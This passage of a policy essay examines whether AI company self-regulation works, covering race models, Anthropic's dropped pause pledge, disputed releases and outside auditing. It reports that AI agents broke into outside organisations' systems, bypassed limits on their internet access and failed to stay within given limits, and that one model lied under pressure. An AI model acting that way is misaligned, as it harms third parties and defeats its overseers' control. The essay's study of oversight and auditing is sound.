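The limit also affects which precautions a company chooses. A company worth $50 billion might be able to afford only one of two equally expensive measures. The first would remove a 1% chance of a $10 billion accident, and the second would remove a 0.1% chance of a $5 trillion catastrophe. The first would save the company an expected $100 million, but the second would save it only an expected $50 million, because it can lose no more than the $50 billion it is worth. The company would choose the first, although the second would save the public an expected $5 billion.

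Anthropic's prospectus warned that the damages from a catastrophic AI incident could be too large to insure, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. The company held $131.7 billion in cash and similar assets at the end of June, Mint reports. Victims might not recover much beyond that, because the company's shares would collapse in value at about the time they sued. Larger damages would not help if the company had no money left to pay them.

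### Competition as a threat

A company with close rivals loses business when safety precautions slow it down. Suppose each dollar it spends on safety costs it c dollars in total, including that lost business. The remaining risk then becomes c·k/L. If c is 4, the company with $50 billion to lose cuts its safety spending from $115 million to about $46 million, and the remaining risk rises from 0.1% to 0.4%.

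Its rivals make the same calculation. Askell and colleagues describe the result as a collective action problem, in which every company would be better off if all were careful, but each gains by being a little less careful than the others. If they all cut back on safety, their ranking barely changes and their products become more dangerous. The cities that Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren wrote about had the same problem when each waited for the others to clean up their factories.

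Many collective action problems between companies are good for the public. In a price war, for instance, sellers would all prefer higher prices, but customers benefit from the lower ones. Competition that erodes safety is different because much of the harm falls on people outside the companies. Drug companies also benefit from moving fast, but they have not generally raced to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think this is because regulation, self-regulation, liability and market pressure together make a drug company bear more of the cost of its failures. That supports using private governance alongside the state, but it doesn't show that private governance would be enough on its own.

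They admit that all this depends on being first having an advantage. A later company can copy its rivals' research and learn from their mistakes, which in some industries is worth more than a head start. In AI, the leading American companies are often only a few months apart, according to Mathur, so a company can lose its place by delaying six weeks. But a place that changes hands so often may not be worth much, in which case companies would lose less by being cautious than they fear.

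In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) worked out how bad a race could become under harsh assumptions. Several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team's skill is a random number between 0 and a maximum, μ, and each team chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of skill minus safety wins the race. The probability that its AI works equals its safety level, and if the AI doesn't work, it causes a disaster.

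A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins. If e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team would gain by changing only its own. When no team knows anyone's skill, including its own, a team that gives up a little safety improves its chance of winning in proportion to 1/μ, and the gain from winning is its safety level times e. But the team also takes an extra risk in the cases where it would have won anyway, which are one in n if there are n teams. The gain and the risk balance when every team chooses a safety level of μ/(e·n), or complete safety if that number is above 1.

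They solved two other cases, one in which each team knows its own skill and another in which everyone knows everyone's. If μ is 2, so that skill can matter twice as much as dropping every precaution, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows its own skill | Everyone knows everyone's skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
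| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More enmity between teams makes the race more dangerous, and adding teams usually does too. The exception is when each team knows only its own skill and skill matters a great deal. Then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. The usual result is still a problem for anyone who expects safety to come from having many centres of development.

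When teams know each other's skill, the danger rises because the leader can see how close its nearest rival is. The leader is then as careful as its lead allows, with a safety level equal to its lead divided by e, up to complete safety. Amodei's account of Mythos fits this fairly well, since Anthropic had a lead of several months and used much of it for caution. The result does not count against disclosing safety practices, because the teams in the model learn about each other's skill but not about each other's precautions.

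The model is too simple for its percentages to forecast what AI companies will do. It has one race with one winner, and it leaves out customers, courts and second chances. In the model, precautions only slow a team down and never help it sell anything. Real competition in AI may continue indefinitely, which would give companies some reason to care what happens after the next release.

### Competition as a spur

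People the race model leaves out might reward a careful company. In the spending model, these rewards lower c, the full cost of a dollar spent on safety. If each dollar brings back 50 cents in extra sales, the company with $50 billion to lose spends about $150 million, and the remaining risk falls to 0.05%. But each dollar would have to bring back 99 cents for the company to cut the risk to 0.001%, the level that would suit the public.

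Buyers may well pay that much to protect themselves from harm, provided they can tell a safe product from a dangerous one. But as with ServiceNow's certification, they have little reason to pay for the safety of strangers, so what they will pay closes the gap only when the same precaution protects both buyers and strangers.

A company can also tie its sales to its safety work. In TIME's May 2025 article *New Claude Model Prompts Safeguards at Anthropic*, Anthropic argues that its safety framework gives it a commercial reason to finish safeguards in time, because otherwise it can't release the model and may lose customers. This works as long as the company obeys its own rule, but a company under enough pressure can rewrite the rule.

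Recruits may be better judges than customers, because many of them understand the technology and several companies want to hire them. Amodei says he asks people who join Anthropic because of a safety practice to mention it to the companies they turned down, and that those companies then take more interest in it. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes this approvingly but suspects that some candidates praise whatever they think Anthropic wants to hear. Recruitment probably spreads good practices that are easy to copy, but a practice that would shorten a company's lead by several months is much harder to imitate.

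Investors' reaction to Anthropic's pause in November was mildly encouraging. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares jumped on the news. Tech Trenches puts the rise at about 7% but adds that index funds had to buy the shares that day for unrelated reasons. The rise therefore doesn't show that investors will pay for caution, but they evidently didn't regard a six-week pause as a serious loss.

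Reputation affects L, because a company that causes a scandal loses future business as well as paying for the damage. This brings its own loss closer to the public's if outsiders learn who was responsible and customers have a better alternative, but neither is certain. KTVU reports that Google's Gemini broke into three companies during a test in May 2026, and that Google disclosed this in September after an inquiry by the Wall Street Journal. By then OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed similar break-ins, so a customer who wanted to punish one of the four companies had few competitors to choose from that hadn't disclosed one.

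Companies that deal with each other for years can also keep a bargain without a court. Each stays careful because it expects the others to retaliate if it doesn't. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025), a preliminary working paper, summarises the standard conditions for this. The companies must be patient, expect to go on dealing with each other indefinitely, and be able to see what the others do. Dasdan thinks AI development fails these conditions. That seems too sweeping for the exchange of jailbreaks, which costs little and gives each company something it can check. It seems more accurate for testing, because a company can drop a fortnight of it without its rivals noticing.

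Companies may also be too impatient to cooperate. A company that expects its next model to put it permanently ahead has little reason to worry about later retaliation. Askell and colleagues list five things that make cooperation easier: trust, large shared gains, little exposure if others cheat, little to gain from cheating, and large shared losses if everyone cheats. Outside inspection would help build trust and limit exposure to others' cheating. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs predictable, verifiable slowdowns instead of each company's ad hoc decisions.

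Shared losses are perhaps the most promising of the five. One company's accident can frighten the public and bring restrictions on every company, so each has a stake in its rivals' safety. Suppose an accident at any one of four companies would cost each of them $50 billion. Acting alone, a company would count only its own $50 billion and leave a risk of 0.1%. If the four decided together, they would count all $200 billion and want that company to spend about $184 million, which would lower the risk to 0.025%. That would be an improvement, but the risk would still be 25 times what the public would want.

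However, the other three can get it only if they can make the careless company spend the money. If they can't fine it or shut it out, they have a commercial reason to ask the government to intervene. Amodei did so in November, when he called for compulsory testing of frontier models and wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

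## Have AI companies kept the safety rules they set themselves?

AI companies have made enough public promises since 2023 that outsiders can check Amodei's warning against their record, which is mixed. Many of the rules are worded so loosely that careful readers disagree about whether a company broke them.

### Promises to the White House

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. These included testing their models for dangerous behaviour, protecting the models' weights, and rewarding outsiders who reported flaws. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024.

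*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no questions based on the commitments, using only what each company had itself published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every answer separately and agreed on about three-quarters of the 480, and the whole team settled the rest. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%, and Apple scored lowest with 13%.

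Companies did best where publicity helped them. All 16 described what their models could do, which is also good advertising. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public safety information with the government. On protecting model weights the average was 17%, and eleven companies scored nothing. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, but the companies' individual scores fit only the lower figure.)

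A zero meant the researchers found no public proof, so it could reflect secrecy rather than neglect. A company has good reason not to describe how it watches for thieves among its staff. But at least one company had published something on each security question, so companies didn't need to stay completely silent.

The scores could also overstate how much a company had done. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some abuse. Several companies got full marks for labelling AI-made pictures and sound because they made no models that produced either.

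The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places, averaging 74% against 41% for the other ten companies. Belonging to an industry body may improve conduct, but part of the gap exists because membership itself helped companies score. Most of the companies that earned a point for sharing information about risks earned it through their membership of the Forum. The members are also mostly the largest developers, which have the most to publish. Wang and colleagues suspect that the companies that signed first had businesses that already fitted the commitments.

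The study's main limit is that it cannot show whether any company did anything because it had promised to. The White House set up no way to monitor the commitments, so the first thorough check came from academics two years later, when most of the models concerned were out of date.

### The Future of Life Institute's grades

A more recent assessment, by the Future of Life Institute, uses evidence up to 3 June 2026. The institute collected public documents on nine companies, sent them a survey that five answered, and sorted the results under 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment and whistleblowing. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew, deciding for themselves how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades.

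Anthropic came first with 2.66 out of 4.3, roughly a C+. OpenAI scored 2.28, Google DeepMind 2.01 and Meta 1.32, while xAI, Mistral and the Chinese company DeepSeek failed. The leading companies look much worse here than in the White House study, largely because Wang and colleagues asked whether a company had documented a step, while the institute's experts judged whether its steps were good enough. A low grade therefore doesn't show that a company broke a promise.

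The institute says that it had to take companies' official reports as true, and that it often couldn't tell whether a company had poor practices or had disclosed too little about them. One of its reviewers called the section on current harms "not a fully representative assessment". The institute also doesn't publish the individual grades, so outsiders can't see how much the seven experts disagreed.

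There are other reasons to treat the grades with caution. One indicator is whether a company answered the institute's own survey, and another is whether it endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A careful company might reasonably refuse to sign that call. One of the seven experts also leads Encode, an advocacy group whose general counsel has accused OpenAI of breaking its own rules. Two indicators out of 37 can't have changed the ranking much, but the grades are still closer to informed opinions than to measurements, and most of the people who gave them want stricter control.

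The index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to stop on their own if a model became too dangerous, and that some had made their restraint depend on what competitors did. Anthropic was the most open about changing its pledge and explained its reasons at length.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, committed the company from 2023 not to train or release a model capable of causing a catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Many readers understood this as a promise to pause if the safeguards weren't ready. Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, dropped the commitment.

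*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, describes what changed. Anthropic kept the safeguards it already had, including filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. It moved more demanding safeguards, such as security strong enough to keep a foreign state from stealing its models, to a list of recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic will adopt those if its competitors do or if it has a clear lead. In exchange, the company promised to publish a roadmap of non-binding safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the risks of its models, including some that only its own staff use.

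Anthropic (2026) blamed the old policy's failure partly on the state of testing. The company had assumed that a model would clearly cross a threshold, and that this would persuade other companies and governments to act. Instead, its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that it was high. Laboratory trials might have settled the matter, but they took so long that more powerful models were available before the trials ended. Anthropic added that the American government had turned against safety regulation and that no company could meet the strictest requirements alone.

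Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR devise the idea of responsible scaling policies in 2023, led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy. Under the old version, Anthropic would have had to stop or slow down if it found that a model had crossed the next threshold. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Karnofsky writes that he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that the models lacked the dangerous capabilities. He doesn't believe Anthropic made unreasonable decisions, but he thought the pressure was distorting its view of the risks.

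This testimony is valuable, although it also supports his case for the rewrite. It points to a weakness in any rule that a company both writes and judges. The more a bad test result would harm the company, the more its staff will want a good one. Putting a framework into law doesn't fix this unless someone else runs the tests, because a legal penalty would create the same temptation.

Karnofsky credits the old policy with a partial success. To meet its standard on chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic had to make its models much harder to jailbreak. Researchers had to build filters, product teams had to run them cheaply, and somebody had to deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked. He believes the company would not have managed this without a public target, but he is unsure whether the result was worth the effort. He thinks the target motivated the company because it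 was difficult but achievable. The next target was security against state-backed thieves, which Anthropic might have needed within two years. He saw no way to reach it in that time without halting development or nearly halting it.

This supports a modest case for self-regulation. A company can use a public promise to push itself to take precautions that don't threaten its competitive position, but Anthropic gave up its promise when keeping it might have meant falling behind.

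Critics thought that Anthropic had misled them. In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong, one wrote that employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company, and argued that a commitment the company could change at any time was no commitment. Another said that people had made career decisions because of the policy. Karnofsky replied that he had seen few details of who promised what to whom, and that he had always expected such policies to change a great deal. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi describes the change as abandoning earlier commitments, and points out that Karnofsky didn't work at Anthropic when it made them.

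The text of the old policy partly supports both sides. An escape clause let Anthropic relax its safeguards if a competitor lacked them. But the clause was in a footnote, and the policy's first version limited it to an "extreme emergency". Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that its commitments were binding.

Williams and Freund initially disliked the new policy but later came to favor it. They argue that if Anthropic was never going to pause, it was better to admit this than to leave in place a promise it would break. In their view, keeping the old policy and using its escape clause would have tempted the company to understate how much danger its own models added. They still worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments but not the new reports, and they note that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

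Their case for honesty is persuasive, but they concede a good deal to people who want legal compulsion, as does Karnofsky. He doesn't believe a policy like this will make any frontier developer slow down much on its own, and he thinks some would treat a competitor's pause as an opportunity. He thought regulators might conclude from the rewrite that "We can't leave this up to the companies", and he wrote that this was true.

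Anthropic broke no rule by making the change, because it had always kept the right to amend the policy. It removed the rule before complying became a serious burden. Private enforcement imposed at most a light penalty. Some people who follow AI safety closely trusted the company less afterwards, but investors valued it at about $1.3 trillion nine months later.

### Three disputed releases

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software and the first it had rated "High" for cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies' promises, said that OpenAI's safety framework required safeguards at this rating in case the model was misaligned and deceived its developers or sabotaged their work, and that OpenAI had released the model without them. OpenAI denied breaking the framework, which Californian law had required it to follow since January (Nolan,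 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

OpenAI defended itself in the *GPT-5.3-Codex* system card, the safety document it published with the model. The company wrote that it had "recently realized" that its framework's wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require the safeguards only for a model that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods, and that it had seen no evidence of such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex.

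The same document makes this defence look weaker. OpenAI admitted that it had neither a robust test nor a clear threshold for long-range autonomy, so it relied on tests of related skills. It also wrote that the model's results in simulated cyberattacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". An American government testing centre found that the model was still making progress on hard problems after tens of hours. However, the model solved none of the challenges in one outside company's test of long, multi-stage attacks. Improved autonomy also doesn't prove that the model had enough of it to be dangerous, though OpenAI had never said how much would be enough.

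OpenAI monitored the copies of the model that its own staff used and found little sign of misalignment. It acknowledged that it monitored them only after the event, so it could not prevent harm as its full safeguards would need to. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, didn't find the framework ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that even if it was ambiguous, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

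OpenAI may be telling the truth about what it meant by its rule. The strongest complaint is that it interpreted the rule in its own favour, in a document released with the product, and no private body had the authority to overrule it. California's attorney general wouldn't say whether the state was investigating.

The evidence on Google and xAI comes from the Midas Project, which campaigns as well as monitors. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes Google's 12 February 2026 update to Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 that spends longer reasoning about a question. The updated mode scored 84.6% on a test of abstract puzzles, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new safety tests when an update brings "a material increase in performance".

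When asked about new tests, Google said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the tests of that model still applied. It later said that it had run additional tests and that they confirmed the update was safe. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety document. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on this newer model all along.

If she is right, the public used a new frontier model for a week while Google pointed to the tests of an older one. Her inference is reasonable but unconfirmed. Google's replies also suggest that any fault lay in what it published rather than what it tested. Skill at abstract puzzles is weak evidence of danger, but Google had chosen better performance as the trigger. Outsiders can't settle the matter because only Google knows which model was running and what the extra tests found.

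In August 2025, xAI published a framework saying it would not release a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of whether a model stays honest under pressure. According to Gallagher, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1 a week later, though it lied 71.9% of the time on the test. The company replied that the limit didn't apply because the model was for coding. Gallagher answers that dishonesty matters more in a model that acts with little supervision, which seems right. xAI could also have exempted coding models when it wrote the framework. It later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which lied 49% of the time. The limit may have led xAI to make its models more honest, or xAI may only have aimed to pass the test.

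xAI's apparent breach is the clearest partly because its rule was the clearest. Anyone can check its 71.9% result against its 50% limit, but people outside OpenAI can't tell how much autonomy would break OpenAI's rule. Public criticism is the main private penalty for breaking a framework, and it falls hardest on precise promises, which gives companies a reason to write vague ones.

In all three disputes the model stayed on the market. Critics got replies and some press coverage, but no customer, investor or insurer is known to have taken any action. Even if nothing serious went wrong, as the companies might say, a rule that a company sets aside whenever it thinks a release is safe adds little to the company's own judgement.

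### When AI agents broke into other people's systems

The break-ins that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed in 2026 are a better test of private enforcement than arguments about wording, because the victims were outsiders.

The attack on Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI worked out on 20 July, four days after that disclosure, that its own agents had probably carried out the attack, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). OpenAI then investigated itself, and two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, published their own reports in late August.

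State attorneys general had reacted sooner. On 4 August a group of them told OpenAI, in *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), that it may have broken state and federal law. They cited press reports that monitoring systems had been disconnected during some earlier tests and that employees sometimes struggled to keep up with the data from several evaluations running at once. These are allegations, and OpenAI's staff may remember things differently. If the reports are accurate, people inside the company could have seen that its controls were weak before anyone outside was harmed.

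The incident also revived the argument about who interprets OpenAI's framework. In Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026), Calvin said the model involved appeared to meet the framework's definition of "Critical", which would have required safeguards before development continued. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, thought a plain reading of the framework supported Calvin. On 1 September, seven weeks after the attack, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" in cybersecurity, the first of its models to get that rating. This doesn't settle whether the July models should already have had it.

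Anthropic itself discovered break-ins by its Claude models, but slowly. Anadolu Agency's July 2026 article *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* reported that the break-ins dated back to April. Anthropic discovered and disclosed them in July, about three months after the earliest one. Google took about four months to disclose its own incidents, and did so only after an inquiry from the Wall Street Journal.

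A victim, a newspaper and a developer's own staff each revealed one of these cases. Defenders of private governance can fairly say that private parties provided some oversight in all three. But victims and newspapers act after the damage is done, and a victim can report an intrusion only if it notices it. Hugging Face is a technology company that works with AI every day, whereas a small firm or a local hospital might have taken much longer to notice, or never noticed at all.

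Judging from public accounts, the groups with financial power did less. No insurer is known to have cancelled a policy, and no large customer is known to have left because of an incident. The most visible consequence for OpenAI was one it imposed on itself. Hugging Face had to deal with an attack it had done nothing to invite.

### When companies stopped

For two weeks after the attack, OpenAI paused the trial-and-error training that prepares its latest models for release, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). The company also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August.

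In September, OpenAI said it would also pause all other training and testing of its most capable models, along with any use of them that involved tools. The Press Trust of India, in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026), attributed the pause to an agent that had bypassed restrictions on its internet access five days earlier. The Associated Press instead linked it to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed American government websites. In both accounts, OpenAI was responding to something that had already gone wrong.

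The same is true of Anthropic, which responded to its break-ins by halting external cyber evaluations and its riskier training tasks. Stopping an unsafe test protects outsiders, but the company then learns less about what its models can do. A long halt would be a poor safety measure unless Anthropic used the time to make the tests safer, which its account suggests it did.

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October but shelved it in September, before the model had harmed anyone outside the company. Reuters reported that the model didn't reliably stay within the limits it had been given (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026). This is the best evidence in the record that a developer's internal checks can stop a product it wants to sell.

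This is an imperfect test of what a company would do if no government were watching. By then state attorneys general had written to OpenAI, and another public failure would have been far more damaging than a cancelled release. The company probably acted partly out of real concern, partly from fear of regulators and lawsuits, and partly for commercial reasons, since businesses don't want to buy an agent that exceeds its instructions.

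No one has published how much these decisions cost. OpenAI's two-week pause on some kinds of training delayed future models, but the company could keep selling its existing ones. Cancelling the release of GPT-6.1 Astra cost more, because OpenAI had already paid to develop the model and lost whatever it would have earned that autumn. Anthropic's halted evaluations probably cost it little revenue directly, while its later training delay was probably more expensive. The companies have shown that they will accept delays of weeks and, in one case, give up a finished product, but none is yet known to have permanently given up a lead over its competitors.

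In February, Karnofsky doubted that a policy like Anthropic's would make any frontier developer slow down significantly. Even a pause of weeks is more than he seemed to expect, but he may still be right about the policies. Anthropic paused some of its training five months after removing its promise to pause, so the promise can't have caused the pause.

There is better evidence that OpenAI's framework affected what the company did. On 7 August, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the "Critical" level, and it paused internal work on the model that didn't meet stricter controls (Reuters, *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*, August 2026). This is close to what the framework prescribes, and a company that wanted only to protect its schedule could have waited for firmer evidence. But the framework was not the only pressure on OpenAI,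 which made the statement less than four weeks after the Hugging Face attack and three days after the attorneys general had written.

Managers made all these decisions themselves, and they could decide how long each halt would last. In September OpenAI said it would resume training when it was confident that it had additional safeguards in place. It did not name anyone outside the company who had to agree.

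## Can auditors chosen and paid by the developer enforce anything?

OpenAI has let independent groups test early versions of its models since GPT-4, according to its *Strengthening safety with external testing*, and other developers have similar arrangements. Testing a model, auditing a company and enforcing a finding are different jobs, though people often call all of this auditing. A tester finds out what a model can do, such as whether it can plan a cyberattack. An auditor checks whether a company's safety claims are true and whether its practices meet some standard, which requires access to much more than the model. Enforcing a finding means making the company act on it, for instance by delaying a release.

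An organisation can be very good at testing and still have no power to enforce anything. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested GPT-5.5 in 2026 and found a universal jailbreak, one that works across many kinds of request, after six hours of expert work. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but that the institute couldn't properly test the final version. OpenAI still decided whether to release the model.

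An evaluator can also decline to vouch for a model, and has few stronger measures when acting alone. Apollo Research, which specialises in testing models for deception, gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, according to its *Scheming research*. This doesn't mean that Apollo thought the model was dangerous, and Anthropic released it.

Testers have often had little time as well. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* collects examples from the companies' and evaluators' own documents. METR had two weeks for one OpenAI model in 2025 and did most of its work on Claude 3.7 Sonnet in one week. The British institute received an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 seven days before launch.

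### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how far outsiders can rely on an audit. Its many authors include Dean Ball and staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, organizations that would get some of the work if auditing grew. Not all the authors endorse every claim.

| Level | Time and access | What an auditor might conclude | What it could miss |
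|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; can query several versions of a model and read some internal documents | Tests found no sign that the model reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack | Abilities that are hard to draw out; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; sees part of the model's inner workings, training logs and incident records, and interviews staff in several departments | The company ran its tests as it described and followed its own release rule | Problems in whatever the auditor didn't sample; skilled fraud |
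| AAL-3, high | Years; sees everything, may examine any decision, and monitors continuously | The company has no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Collusion, or deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; adds checks on the hardware, tamper-evident records and surprise inspections | The company is keeping to agreed limits even if it is trying to cheat | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

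The paper recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI because it is the best that anyone does today. This is a low minimum, since the auditor takes most of what the company says at face value and the conclusions cover one system and go out of date quickly. AAL-2 is the near-term goal for the leading companies because it is the first level at which auditors rely mainly on evidence they have gathered themselves. In January, Brundage and colleagues thought it could be ready by mid-2026 if companies found ways to protect their trade secrets during an audit and auditors standardised their methods. They considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible at the time, but thought both might be feasible in 2027 if serious investment began soon.

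An AAL-2 audit could have settled some of the disputes over broken rules. Its auditors check that the model they examine is the one the public is using, which outsiders couldn't establish for Google's Deep Think. The auditors would have had more trouble with GPT-5.3-Codex, because OpenAI had never said how much autonomy was too much. Brundage and colleagues see this as a general problem, since companies have made few safety claims precise enough to verify.

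They also want auditors to examine the whole company, because an accurate audit of one product can miss dangers elsewhere. A developer has many models that it never sells, and some have weaker safeguards than the public version. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, so an auditor who had examined only the public products would have missed the risk.

The authors roughly estimate that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. A company that takes in billions every quarter can easily afford any of these. It may care much more about secrecy and what an auditor might publish than about the cost.

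### What the companies pledged in September

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei proposed that frontier developers let outside evaluators work inside their companies. According to Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, evaluators at Anthropic would have about the same access as the company's own risk teams and could publish what they found. Anthropic could remove proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive information, but not a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged the same day to match this with what Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) calls "employee-like access".

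The two pledges require similar trust, although Anthropic's was more specific about what it could hold back. Its exceptions could still cover a lot, since almost anything about an unreleased model is proprietary. Lilian Edwards, a law professor whom Krywko interviewed, expects redactions to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one".

From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. The researchers could read internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. They found several weaknesses. OpenAI said it had fixed those affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups hadn't verified the fixes. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose what it removed, according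 to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

This is decent evidence that inspection can improve safety even when the inspector has no power to punish. But OpenAI had good reason to fix a weakness that could hide its agents' actions from its own staff, so the case is weaker evidence that a company would act on findings when doing so is expensive or embarrassing.

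### What OpenAI signed in November

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire to assess its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Transluce is a nonprofit laboratory, and Goodfire is a company that studies the inner workings of models.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
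| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI selects the employees they may talk to |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest trial-and-error training run | One run; the scope of a second assessment is not yet agreed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no publication of results about internal-only models |
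| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | The findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo's terms are the most detailed. Its team may see relevant code, training data and intermediate versions of models, but only for agreed claims, models and periods. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI may withhold material for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but not merely because it looks bad. Apollo will publish two reports. It can't publish anything it learns only from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. But it can tell readers that OpenAI declined to confirm something, and how redactions weaken its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's right to explain these limits as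 essential.

METR can choose its own priorities and experiments within the training run it examines. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this was narrower than METR's proposal for such assessments. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the first six weeks with about eight more in early 2027, when Transluce would also learn how test results affect release decisions.

Money is the least visible part of these arrangements. METR says in *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* that it takes no payment for its risk assessments, though OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access to models and free use of them. Neither Mother Jones nor ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports what OpenAI pays the other three firms, if it pays them at all. Goodfire's independence is the most doubtful. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi thinks Goodfire's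 role looks much like contract work, and relays a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion, an idea Goodfire reportedly turned down.

None of the terms thezvi quotes lets an evaluator stop or delay a release. Evaluators can publish criticism, which might make a release embarrassing, but OpenAI's release schedule doesn't depend on Apollo's four months.

The agreements also fall short of what Altman pledged. These evaluators have no access to OpenAI's Slack and limited access to staff, while an employee doing safety research could read internal messages and ask colleagues anything. thezvi points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Apollo's work probably comes close to AAL-2 on its chosen question, but nobody is auditing the company at that level.

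Three safety researchers recently fired by OpenAI also thought the terms made it easy to hide things. They had been closely involved in METR's work on the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI said it fired them for sharing information improperly during an outside collaboration. They may be bitter, and OpenAI may have been right about the sharing. But current employees will have noticed the firings, and an evaluator who depends on interviews needs employees who aren't afraid to talk.

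OpenAI chose respected groups, and thezvi is glad that it did so when nobody was forcing it. That gives the company slightly too much credit, since it linked the agreements to its promises under the White House Accord, a pact with the Trump administration. Desai (2026), whose own firm sells such assessments, writes in *Schellman CEO* that the accord leaves open who may carry out an assessment and what independence means.

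### What happens when the audited firm picks the auditor

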